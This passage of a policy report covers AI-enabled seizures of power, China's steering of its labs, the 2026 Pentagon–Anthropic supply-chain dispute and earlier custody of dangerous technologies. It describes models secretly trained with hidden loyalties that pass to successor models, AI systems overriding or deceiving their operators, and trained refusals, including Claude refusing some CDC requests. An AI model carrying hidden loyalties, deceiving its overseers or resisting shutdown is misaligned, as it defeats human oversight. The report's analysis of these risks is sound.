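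The head of a lab would be better placed to create a hidden loyalty. The lab could train a model to appear law-abiding while secretly serving the chief executive. If AI already did most of the lab's research, few employees would be able to notice. The model could pass the loyalty on to the models it helped to build, and the armed forces could eventually buy one of them. Davidson and colleagues cite experiments in which models concealed a trained behaviour until a particular trigger appeared. Hidden behaviour is therefore possible, but a loyalty that survived several generations of models and guided a complicated plot would be far harder to create.

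A lab's chief executive or a government official could also try to keep the best AI systems for themselves. The executive controls models that the lab has not released, and the official could use classification to restrict access to a government project. With exclusive access, a small group could have superhuman help with political strategy, persuasion, hacking or weapons design while its opponents had none. The group could also use that help to replace soldiers with AI more quickly or to hide an AI system's loyalty to the group from auditors.

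| Route to a coup | Head of state | Head of a lab | Safeguards that Davidson and colleagues propose |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI openly loyal to one leader | Most direct route, through command of the army and civil service | Mostly limited to the lab's own operations | Principles for government use of AI; models that refuse to assist a coup |
| AI with a hidden loyalty | Would usually need a developer's help | Most direct route, through control of training | Audits for hidden loyalties; several independent suppliers for critical systems |
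| Exclusive access to the best AI | Possible through a government project or privileged access | Possible through control of unreleased models | Sharing capabilities with several bodies; outside oversight of AI projects |

Hard nationalization would let one head of state use all three routes. While labs remain private, a president who wants a hidden loyalty has to persuade or coerce a chief executive, who might refuse or tell someone, and a chief executive who wants an army has to deceive the government. This is a good reason to divide custody, although the division is a weaker safeguard if the lab depends on government contracts or the two leaders conspire. A single national project that built all the most capable models would also rule out having several suppliers.

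A ruler could use AI to replace officials who might object sooner than to replace soldiers, because AI can already draft orders, search records and monitor messages. No army could yet operate without people, so a coup by machines alone is not an immediate danger. Gradually replacing officials would also be harder to resist than a coup, since each step could look like an ordinary attempt to save money.

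### An AI that can refuse orders

AI could also make abuse of power harder, because a well-designed system might always refuse illegal orders, which human soldiers sometimes obey. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligent system would need moral or constitutional principles that override its operators' instructions, for the same reason that people may want soldiers to refuse illegal orders.

But someone has to decide what the system treats as illegal, and whoever can rewrite those rules can remove the safeguard. Armed forces are also likely to resist buying a weapon whose manufacturer can limit its lawful use, which was part of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026. One remedy would be to let courts and legislators help write the rules and to require several institutions to approve any change. A president could still ignore the requirement, but that would clearly signal to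 engineers and officers that something was wrong.

Relying on AI systems to resist abuses of power conflicts with preventing loss of control. An AI that overrides its operators whenever it disagrees with them would be dangerous if its judgement were bad, and its operators might not be able to stop it. A narrower rule seems safer, under which the system could decline to help with an obvious seizure of power but would not try to deceive its operators or prevent them from switching it off.

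### Surveillance

Even without a coup, a government can abuse AI by using it for mass surveillance. East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 full-time staff in 1989, roughly one for every 180 inhabitants, and also relied on a large network of informants. States already collect more messages, location records and video than their employees can examine. AI could read and compare these records far more cheaply, so a government could watch most of its population with a much smaller organisation and fewer employees who might object or leak.

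Surveillance makes the other abuses easier. Officials could identify the soldiers most likely to disobey, the employees most likely to talk to journalists and the people who organise protests. Officials could then transfer, dismiss or arrest these people before they acted. Many people would probably censor themselves once they knew a machine could read everything they wrote, even if no official ever did.

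Mass domestic surveillance was one of two uses that Anthropic would not permit in its work for the Pentagon. A company's refusal can delay such a programme, but a government can find another supplier or build its own model. Laws that stop agencies from combining large collections of data without a warrant would apply whichever model they used. Compliance with such laws is also easier to check than compliance with a rule about what an AI may infer, because an auditor can see which databases an agency has connected. Even this safeguard is weaker if nobody outside the agency knows the programme exists.

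### China's steering of private labs

The Cairo Review compares the way Beijing steers China's privately owned labs to building an exoskeleton around the industry. The body that oversees China's central state-owned companies has pushed them to invest in compute and support open-source projects. The country's latest five-year plan covers model evaluations, national monitoring of compute and government purchases of computing services. A lab that depends on the state for chips and customers has good reason to follow the state's priorities without being ordered to.

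Beijing would consider harsher measures in a crisis, such as a war over Taiwan, or if an American lab crossed a dangerous threshold while China still depended on private firms that didn't share the state's aims. It might also act if a lab became indispensable and resisted guidance, or moved too much of its computing or ownership abroad. Even then, The Cairo Review expects tighter licensing, more Communist Party involvement in companies and compulsory government access before any seizure. Officials could also restrict foreigners' use of a model or tell the lab what to do.

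A regulator with the power to block a model that could help start an epidemic can also block one that criticises the government. The Cairo Review lists both help with biological weapons and flows of politically sensitive information among the incidents that might lead Beijing to tighten its control. China's 2023 rules on generative AI already require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values". Without independent courts or a free press, the public has little chance of stopping political censorship while keeping the safety controls.

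State steering has limits. China's labs need to keep their best researchers, but they also need paying customers, contact with researchers elsewhere and freedom to try ideas that officials wouldn't have chosen. In its policy documents, China promises private firms better access to compute and calls for higher pay and easier movement between companies and research institutes. The Cairo Review takes these promises as a sign that Beijing knows orders alone don't work well for frontier AI. Officials also can't find out what a model is learning during training by controlling chips and contracts. They need technical inspectors for that, as U.S. officials would.

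The Cairo Review argues that China's main risk is gradual over-steering, in which each new demand seems manageable but the demands together drive away talent and discourage experiments. It argues that the United States faces the opposite risk, that labs may keep so much autonomy that a crisis leads officials to intervene in a hurry and improvise the legal basis.

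## When the US government overruled a lab: Anthropic in 2026

American officials intervened against Anthropic twice in 2026, both times using laws that Congress had written for other purposes. In March the Department of War declared the company a risk to its supply chain, after Anthropic refused to let the military use its model, Claude, for every lawful purpose. In June the government forced another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, offline. Two lawsuits over the March decision put much of the government's reasoning on the public record.

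### From contract to ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Department of Defense used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, under a looser usage policy than the one for ordinary customers. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), this policy allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The department didn't treat these limits as a danger at the time. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200m.

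That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on a new military platform, and the department insisted on a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials in January to put such a clause in every AI contract. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. In emails to Emil Michael, the department's negotiator, Dario Amodei argued that existing surveillance law did not account for what AI could do and that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

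Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 pm on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, the department's partners and every other agency. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because together they imply that Claude is both too dangerous to use and too important to do without.

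Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies that depended on it up to six months to do so. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred companies that do business with the military from any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic, also wrote the four-page memo justifying the designation on security grounds. The memo is dated 2 March, three days after both announcements, and Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. The department's regulations call for a risk assessment by its under secretary for intelligence, but the officials who recommended the designation relied instead on an analysis from the chief information officer and attached Michael's memo.

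On 4 March, the day Anthropic received its designation letter, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to an agreement. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic vs. DoW #6* shows that the only change Michael still required was to replace "only as permitted under" with "in accordance with" in a clause about surveillance.

### Two statutes and two courts

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company challenged each designation in a different court. Both laws let officials exclude a supplier whose products someone might tamper with, but they define the risk differently.

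| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or otherwise "manipulate" it |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
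| Decision | Struck down on 27 August | Upheld 2–1 on 25 September |

In California, Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March that blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's boycott and the Section 3252 designation. The government appealed, but both sides later agreed to suspend the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. In August Lin found no real dispute about the facts that mattered, so she decided the case without a trial and gave final judgment for Anthropic on most of its claims.

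Lin held that a company that openly disagrees with its customer is not an adversary planning sabotage. Section 3252 also gave Hegseth no power to bar Anthropic from other agencies or from contractors' unrelated business. The law requires a secretary to find that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, but the department's file described no alternatives it had considered. Officials also violated Anthropic's right to due process by giving it no chance to respond before they acted.

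Lin's most serious finding was that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, in violation of the First Amendment. Michael had written in his memo that the risk grew as Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" in the press. Once a company shows that its speech was a substantial motive, the government must prove that it would have acted the same way without the speech. Lin found that the government had not proved this. She left the department free to choose another supplier, and International Business Times' *Judge Rules Pentagon Illegally Punished AI Firm Anthropic* quotes her condition that it do so lawfully.

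### The D.C. Circuit's reasoning

The D.C. Circuit was more deferential from the start. On 8 April, after the United States had gone to war with Iran, it refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. MeriTalk reported that the court weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the danger of judges managing military technology during a war.

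Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the September opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. They read "manipulate" in the 2018 Act to include training a model so that it won't perform certain tasks. This definition covered what Anthropic did to the product, regardless of its motive. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority required only a reasonable determination and resolved ambiguities in the government's favour because national security was at stake.

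The majority relied on two events. Claude had refused some requests at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and Anthropic and the department had disagreed about whether Anthropic's terms allowed Claude's use in an overseas military operation. Katsas concluded that the department could reasonably fear that a defence system supported by Claude might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

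The majority accepted that the department had skipped procedures that the Act requires before a designation, but called this a harmless error because following them would not have changed Hegseth's decision. They rejected the due process claim because the department had notified Anthropic promptly and then let it contest the exclusion. They also found no causal link between Anthropic's advocacy and the designation, which they attributed to Anthropic refusing a contract term.

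Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had aimed the Act at threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not at an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor must accept the secretary's demands or risk being labelled a national security threat. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) asks whether the label could now apply to a logistics company that refuses to send its employees into a war zone without enough protection.

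The different definitions explain much of the split between the courts. The D.C. Circuit held that the 2018 Act does not require a bad motive, and it did not dispute that Section 3252 does or that Anthropic lacked one. The constitutional findings are harder to reconcile. Although Lin was reviewing Trump's and Hegseth's broader measures as well as a designation, both courts had to decide why the department acted against Anthropic, and they gave opposite answers.

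### The challenge as of December 2026

On 13 October Anthropic asked the three judges, or all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit, to rehear the case. Anthropic argued that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreigners into one that could apply to every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Supporters of the request included Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, according to Foretek (2026) in *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*. The government replied on 18 November that the case raised no legal questions broad enough to need the full court, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*.

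Such requests usually fail, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects this one to succeed because the court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer also thinks the dissent and the conflict with California improve Anthropic's chances. The court had announced no decision by late November, and there was no public sign of one in early December.

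The 2018 Act designation therefore remains in force, while Lin's judgment still blocks the wider measures. According to Mondaq, a military contractor may have to remove Claude from its work for the department but can often keep using it elsewhere in its business. Steptoe noted in October that the department had still not posted the formal exclusion order it needs to apply the ban broadly. Even so, Michael told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk and that the department was not using Claude for "war activities", according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

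### Fable 5 and the June executive order

The March measures restricted who could use Claude in government work. In June the government made Claude Fable 5, one of two models withdrawn for 18 days, unavailable to everyone.

The public knows much less about this decision than about the supply chain designation. The government has not published a full account of who made the decision, what evidence they had or what level of danger would justify doing it again. It does not have to, as the Cato Institute complained. Anthropic's lawsuits forced the department to produce its file on the March designation, which showed Lin that the designation rested on a four-page memo. Without a similar file for June, outsiders can't tell whether officials stopped a serious threat or overreacted to a weak warning.

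Trump's executive order of the same month left labs free to refuse the new 30-day testing channel. But a lab that had seen the government take a model off the market could reasonably conclude that refusing was risky. The order may help a cautious lab, since officials who have tested a model have less reason to panic when it comes out. However, it does not specify which test results would lead officials to intervene.

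### Did Anthropic want a veto?

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. His supporters can make a serious democratic argument that voters choose the government, Congress and the courts decide what it may lawfully do, and nobody elected the head of a software company to add further limits. The military would also struggle to plan a war if each supplier could refuse uses it objected to. Another lab might, for example, object to helping defend an ally.

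Michael and Anthropic dispute whether the company sought such a veto. Michael wrote in his memo that Anthropic had demanded an approval role in operational decisions. He later said this referred to a meeting on 4 December 2025, at which Anthropic's leaders told the department to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of their limits. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, swore that the company never wanted to approve operations. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic had offered a clause denying itself any right to "control or veto" the department's lawful operational decisions. Michael replied that Heck had attended only 20 minutes of four months of negotiations.

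Both accounts could be largely true. If only the supplier can waive a contract's ban on a use, the military needs the supplier's permission for that use, even if the supplier claims no say over anything else. Anthropic did want a veto in that narrow sense. But the department had agreed to the same limits for Claude Gov, and it could buy from other labs, some of which had accepted its terms.

Anthropic also had little means of enforcing its limits during an operation. It couldn't see the military's prompts, and it couldn't alter or shut down a model once the department had deployed it. Michael had warned in the memo that the company might disable Claude in the middle of a battle, but the government later abandoned the claim that Anthropic could manipulate deployed models. It argued instead that Anthropic might secretly train its objections into a model before it was deployed.

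That fear has some technical basis, because neither a lab nor its customer can fully predict what a large model will do. "This is a fundamental black box," Rao said at the May hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But this is true of every frontier model, and Lin noted that the government conceded Claude was no riskier than the others in this respect. The department and its cloud suppliers also test each model before using it, and limits that a company states openly are easier to test for than hidden ones.

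The two events that the D.C. Circuit relied on are weak evidence of sabotage. The CDC had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, not Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the refusals. Michael said an Anthropic executive, talking to a software vendor, had questioned Claude's use in the military operation. He identified no attempt to stop it, and Amodei told the department before the designation that Anthropic had no objection. Steptoe instead describes the government's evidence as a claim by Anthropic that a potential operation would violate its terms. If Anthropic said that, the department had better reason to worry about relying on Claude in a war, but still no evidence of secret tampering.

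Michael later described the limits more broadly, telling CNBC in November that Anthropic wouldn't allow Claude to be used for battlefield management or weapons development. But in the California record, only the restrictions on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare remained in dispute. The military had relied heavily on Claude for targeting in Iran, mainly through Palantir software, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic*.

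### Was the government punishing Anthropic?

The argument that the government was punishing Anthropic is strongest for the measures that had nothing to do with weapons. Trump's order would have stopped even the National Endowment for the Arts from using Claude to design a website, an example from Lin that appears in Mondaq's *The Orwell Card*. Hegseth's order would have made a contractor choose between its military work and using Claude in an unrelated business. Neither order was necessary to keep an unreliable model out of a missile system.

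The government's dealings with Anthropic also make it hard to believe that officials feared sabotage. They threatened to compel the company to supply Claude, and they kept negotiating with it after the designation. In April they discussed using its new Mythos model, which is particularly good at finding security flaws, and the National Security Agency had reportedly begun to deploy it. Michael called Mythos a separate national security matter. That may explain why officials wanted the model, but it doesn't explain why they would accept such a sensitive tool from a company they suspected of sabotage.

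The government's best reply is that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without losing any contracts, and officials acted only when it refused their clause. But Lin said Anthropic's limits had also been in place for years, and officials acted only after the dispute became public. The timing can't show whether officials were reacting to the refusal or to the publicity, because the deadline for the clause fell a day after Amodei's public refusal.

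Michael's memo is more useful because it gives both motives. He wrote that the risk increased when Anthropic insisted on its terms, and increased further when it used the negotiations for publicity. The D.C. Circuit seems right that the refusal mattered. But Lin's question was whether the refusal alone would have led to the same penalties, and the government gave her little evidence that it would. The department had a legitimate reason to stop buying a product whose terms it disliked, but it could have done that without labeling the supplier a security threat, and the wider boycott looks like punishment.

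The penalties led more than a hundred of Anthropic's business customers to ask about the consequences of working with it, and trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment. Anthropic estimated that the full measures could cost it several billion dollars in 2026 revenue. It still completed its record stock-market listing in November, so the government did not cripple it, but Lin's injunction had blocked the broadest measures for most of the months before the listing.

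### Which powers changed hands

The March dispute was about who decides how a model may be used. Anthropic kept its two limits and lost the military's war work. The department can still require other labs to allow "any lawful use", and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of its break with Anthropic. Much of the power to decide how the military may use models has therefore passed to the state, because a lab that wants the contracts must accept that clause or negotiate an exception. Using the Defense Production Act might have transferred the power directly, but Hegseth only threatened to do so.

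Anthropic still decides how to train its models, but the D.C. Circuit has made some of those decisions more expensive by treating trained refusals as possible grounds for exclusion. If the ruling stands, labs that want military contracts will have a reason to train fewer refusals into their models. They might remove some refusals that would endanger soldiers, but also some that could stop an official from using AI to seize power.

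The designation did not give the government Anthropic's weights or a general right to inspect its research. The department already tested models before deploying them. In the Fable 5 case, the government took control of release and stopping for 18 days, then gave it back but kept the ability to do the same again. This was temporary soft nationalization, since Anthropic remained a private company throughout.

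## State and private custody of earlier dangerous technologies

The two interventions against Anthropic are too recent to show how well governments or companies look after a dangerous technology over decades. Nuclear power, biological weapons, hacking tools and airliners have longer histories. The table compares six cases, starting with three in which a government held the hazard, followed by three in which a company did.

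| Case | Who held the hazard | What failed | Who found out, and when | What corrected it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US radiation experiments, 1944–1974 | Federal agencies, above all the Atomic Energy Commission | Doctors exposed people to radiation, often without recorded consent | Officials knew from the start; most of the public learned in 1993–94 | A presidential inquiry, compensation and a review of research rules |
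| Sverdlovsk anthrax leak, 1979 | Soviet military | Staff left out a filter | US intelligence suspected it within months; Russia admitted it in 1992 | The end of the Soviet Union |
| EternalBlue, 2017 | US National Security Agency | Someone stole a hacking tool | The agency, some time after the theft; the public in April 2017 | A Microsoft update, for those who installed it |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | A private utility | A valve stuck open and operators misread the signs | The public, the same day | New federal rules and an industry inspection body |
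| Fukushima, 2011 | TEPCO, a private utility | A tsunami flooded a poorly defended plant | The public, the same day | A new regulator; the state took control of TEPCO |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018–19 | Boeing | Software pushed two airliners into fatal dives | Investigators, within weeks of the first crash | Regulators grounded the aircraft; Boeing redesigned the software |

### What the state custodians kept secret

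Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946 to manage atomic energy for military and civilian purposes. A second law, in 1954, made commercial nuclear power possible but created a conflict of interest by telling the AEC both to encourage the industry and to regulate its safety. During the 1960s critics increasingly complained that the AEC's rules on radiation, reactor safety and plant siting were too weak, according to *Our History*, by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which later took over as regulator. By 1974 even supporters of nuclear power wanted different agencies to do the two jobs. Congress separated them 20 years after the 1954 law, in a split that *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025) dates to 19 January 1975.

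The AEC also kept secrets that had little to do with national security. From 1945, Manhattan Project doctors injected hospital patients with plutonium to learn how the body retains and excretes it. Shortly before the AEC took over the project's work, a senior medical officer advised declassifying one of the reports on the injections, but the AEC refused. *The AEC's Reaction*, by ACHRE, the committee President Clinton set up in 1994 to investigate such experiments, quotes an official who feared "a devastating lawsuit" and the publicity it would bring.

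In 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) wrote rules that required patients' consent and some prospect that the treatment would help them. All 17 earlier plutonium injections had failed to meet these standards, which gave the AEC another reason to hide them. It withheld its main plutonium report from the public until 1971, even though many safety procedures relied on the data. Most Americans learned of the injections only in 1993, when a New Mexico newspaper identified some of the patients. The Los Angeles Times (1995) reported that the government did not fully disclose 250 deliberate releases of radiation near Pueblo land in New Mexico until 1994. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments found that officials also kept secret some of the principles they used to decide what to withhold.

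The Soviet Union concealed a deadlier failure, in which anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk on 2 April 1979 and drifted south on the wind. Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994), in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, list 66 deaths and place nearly all the cases they could map in a strip about four kilometres long downwind of the plant. Wampler and Blanton (2001), in *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak*, put the deaths at 68 or more and report that maintenance staff had failed to replace a filter in a vent.

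The Soviet military did not tell even the local health authorities what had happened. Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again* suggests that the health authorities might have saved more lives if they had known. Doctors confirmed anthrax for themselves on 11 April. According to the dates Meselson and colleagues list, at least 21 of the 66 victims were dead by the end of that day. No one can say how many of them an earlier warning would have saved, since inhaled anthrax often kills even patients who get antibiotics. Officials blamed tainted meat, and the KGB, the Soviet security service, confiscated the hospital records.

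The cover-up misled at least one eminent outside expert. An émigré newspaper in West Germany reported a germ accident in October 1979, and US intelligence agencies soon concluded that spores had leaked. But Matthew Meselson, the Harvard biologist who later led the field study, doubted the agencies' second-hand sources and testified in the Senate in 1989 that the evidence supported the Soviet account. He changed his mind only after Russia let his team into the city in 1992 and showed them autopsy slides. His independence and expertise were of little use without access, which is a reason to doubt that outside experts could check a classified AI project from its published results.

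Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, publicly admitted the military's responsibility for the leak in May 1992, 13 years after it happened. The accident had led the Soviet state to build a new plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan and move anthrax production there rather than end it. Wampler and Blanton say the plant could have produced an estimated 300 tons of anthrax spores in 220 days. It belonged to Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that hid much of the weapons programme. Western governments learned the programme's true scale largely from defectors, including Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy director.

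The third state case involves a tool that a thief could copy. The US National Security Agency (NSA) used EternalBlue to break into computers running Microsoft Windows. Some officials discussed whether the underlying flaw was so dangerous that they should tell Microsoft, but the NSA kept using the tool for more than five years, according to the Daily Herald's *NSA never intended for its hacking tool to get out*. One former employee called the intelligence it produced "unreal". The NSA warned Microsoft only after learning of the theft. By then, a former official said, the stolen tools had lost some of their intelligence value.

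In March 2017 Microsoft issued an update to fix a flaw that EternalBlue, a US National Security Agency hacking tool, exploited. A month later a group called the Shadow Brokers published the tool, according to International Business Times' *WannaCry Ransomware Attack*. The WannaCry attack, which began on 12 May, used it to break into computers, lock them and demand a ransom. SC Magazine counted more than 300,000 infected machines. British hospitals cancelled about 19,000 appointments. In June another attack, NotPetya, also used EternalBlue and did damage that a White House estimate put at $10bn. The US government blamed North Korea for WannaCry and the Russian military for NotPetya. By that account, two foreign states had used the American tool within three months of its publication.

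Security experts told Fortune (2017) that the Shadow Brokers and users who had not installed the update were more directly to blame than the NSA. They are right about the last two months before WannaCry, but the security researcher Bruce Schneier objects in *Why the NSA Makes Us More Vulnerable to Cyberattacks* that the flaw had already left critical American systems at risk for years. Hospitals and shipping companies bore most of the losses from a flaw that the NSA had used to gather intelligence.

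### Commercial pressure and weak regulators

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape from a reactor. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, so the operators thought it was shut and cut back the emergency water supply. About half the core melted. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, the accident had no detectable health effects and gave people nearby an average radiation dose of about a sixth of that from a chest X-ray. Even so, more than 100,000 residents fled, as ETHW's *Panic at Three Mile Island* recounts, and the clean-up cost about $1bn.

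The Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island*, published seven months after the accident, found that the company that built the reactor, Babcock & Wilcox, could have prevented it. Valves of the same kind had already stuck open nine times at the company's plants, and it had not told its customers. One of its senior engineers had also warned, 13 months before the accident, that operators needed clearer instructions. This information stayed inside the company because nobody there made sure that it got out, not because anyone had classified it.

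The inquiry also criticized the NRC, which was supposed to be free of the AEC's conflict of interest. The Kemeny Commission found in *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission* that "some of the old promotional philosophy" had survived the split. Inspectors often relied on the companies' own records and made little use of their power to impose fines. After the accident, the NRC proposed a fine of $155,000, the legal maximum, according to Time's *Scathing Look at Nuclear Safety*. The government could also unintentionally discourage safety spending. The Kemeny Commission warned that utilities might put off improvements if the officials who set electricity prices were slow to let them recover the cost.

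The same conflict of interest was worse in Japan, because its nuclear regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and retired officials often took jobs with power companies. In 2000 a former contractor told the regulator that the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) had concealed cracks in its reactors. The regulator gave his name to TEPCO, and the public did not learn of the concealment until 2002.

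In 2008 TEPCO's engineers calculated that a tsunami of more than 15 metres could strike its Fukushima Daiichi plant, whose defences were designed for less than six. TEPCO commissioned further study and told the regulator about the figure on 7 March 2011. Four days later, waves about 14 metres high flooded the plant and three reactors melted down. A parliamentary inquiry concluded that the accident was "man-made", and that regulators and TEPCO's managers had "deliberately postponed" taking precautions, according to Common Dreams' *Fukushima Nuclear Disaster 'Clearly Man-Made', says Parliamentary Panel* (2012). Radiation killed few people, if any, but more than 150,000 left their homes, and Fukushima Prefecture attributes over 2,000 deaths to the strain of evacuation and displacement.

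Boeing is the clearest example of commercial pressure. It launched the 737 MAX in 2011 to compete with a more efficient Airbus, and wanted airlines' pilots to be able to switch to it without expensive simulator training. It promised Southwest Airlines $1m off each aircraft if regulators required that training. The new engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software that could push the nose down based on a single sensor's readings, and did not mention the software in pilots' manuals.

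American law let Boeing employees approve much of the 737 MAX's design on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). This arrangement, known as delegated certification, saves the regulator from hiring thousands of engineers. But in a 2016 company survey, 39% of the Boeing employees who did this work said they had experienced undue pressure. A House committee reported in 2020 that Boeing had withheld crucial information about the aircraft's flight-control software from the FAA.

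Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. The FAA then estimated that, without a fix, the aircraft could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime, but allowed it to keep flying while Boeing worked on one. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, also a 737 MAX, crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. China grounded the aircraft the next day. The United States did so two days later and kept it grounded for 20 months. In January 2020 Boeing estimated its losses at more than $18bn. Congress tightened the FAA's supervision of company employees in December 2020, yet in January 2024 a panel blew out of another 737 MAX in flight because workers had not refitted four bolts.

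Boeing took the risk even though it had a great deal to lose, and it cost the company $18bn. That is a reason for caution about proposals to make AI labs safe by making them pay.

### Price-Anderson and INPO

The Price-Anderson Act sets the best-known legal limit on what a company must pay for a catastrophe. Congress passed it in 1957 because private companies would not build nuclear reactors if one accident could bankrupt them. The Act requires insurance and caps total liability. Each plant now carries about $500m of private cover. If an accident costs more, the owners of the roughly 95 US reactors must contribute up to about $160m per reactor, which brings the total to around $16bn.

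That would cover little of the cost of a disaster like Fukushima, which the Japanese government estimated in 2016 at ¥21.5 trillion, then about $190bn. Japanese law, by contrast, did not cap TEPCO's liability, but the company could not have paid the bill, so the state lent it money and took a majority stake in 2012.

Price-Anderson also gives nuclear companies a reason to stop each other from being careless, because each pays for the others' accidents. If an accident did $10bn of damage, the owners would each owe $100m a reactor after the first $500m, whether or not they had been careless. The careless operator would pay only 1% of the damage through this pool, though it would also lose its own plant. Devanney, a blogger on nuclear power, calls this arrangement "a suicide pact".

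The pool dates from 1975, but the industry acted on this shared interest only after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, when the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). INPO sends experienced engineers to inspect members' plants. It has no legal authority and relies on peer pressure, according to *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency. Some members resisted INPO for the first five years, according to slides published by CSIS. INPO can press a company to shut a plant or replace its executives, and its ratings affect insurance premiums.

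Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other*, judges the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) a surprising success. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) quotes the chair of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) as saying that INPO's inspections are "way more intrusive" than his own agency's. Research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1998 linked INPO's work to fewer unexpected shutdowns. It is hard to know how much credit INPO deserves, because the NRC tightened its rules and stationed more inspectors at plants in the same years.

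INPO has missed serious problems. In March 2002 the owner of the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered severe damage to the lid of its reactor vessel (Performance, Safety, and Health Associates, *Safety Culture Evaluation of the Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station*, 2003). Leaking acid had eaten through the steel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the cooling water. The NRC's inspector general found that the agency had let the plant postpone an inspection partly because of the cost to the owner.

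INPO also keeps its reports from the public, which may make companies more candid with its inspectors. GAO found that the NRC decided about 12 times in two years not to publish a safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry privately. GAO recommended that the NRC publish its own notices regardless.

A body like INPO is an obvious model for the self-regulatory organisation that Jay Clayton's task force may let the labs set up. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, the co-chair of the presidential inquiry suggested a similar body for oil companies, but only in addition to strong federal regulation, Claims Journal (2010) reported. The labs would find INPO harder to copy. Most American utilities had local monopolies in 1979, so sharing safety lessons did not help rivals take their customers. Labs can also train models without insurance, which a reactor needs to operate. And the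 NRC could close a plant whose owner ignored INPO.

Even in nuclear power, the model depends on companies believing that they will suffer for one another's accidents. Camacho found that only one of nine companies in a government programme for new reactors had joined INPO's scheme for suppliers. Some of the others thought it was too early to commit. The NRC plans to inspect existing plants less, partly because it considers the industry's own safety culture so strong.

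### Secrecy and the power to investigate

Once something had visibly gone wrong, the private failures came to light faster. Official inquiries published their accounts of Three Mile Island after seven months and Fukushima after 16. The House committee published its account of the 737 MAX 23 months after the first crash. The public waited 13 years for an admission about Sverdlovsk and almost half a century for a full inquiry into the plutonium injections. The US government has never publicly explained how the Shadow Brokers obtained EternalBlue.

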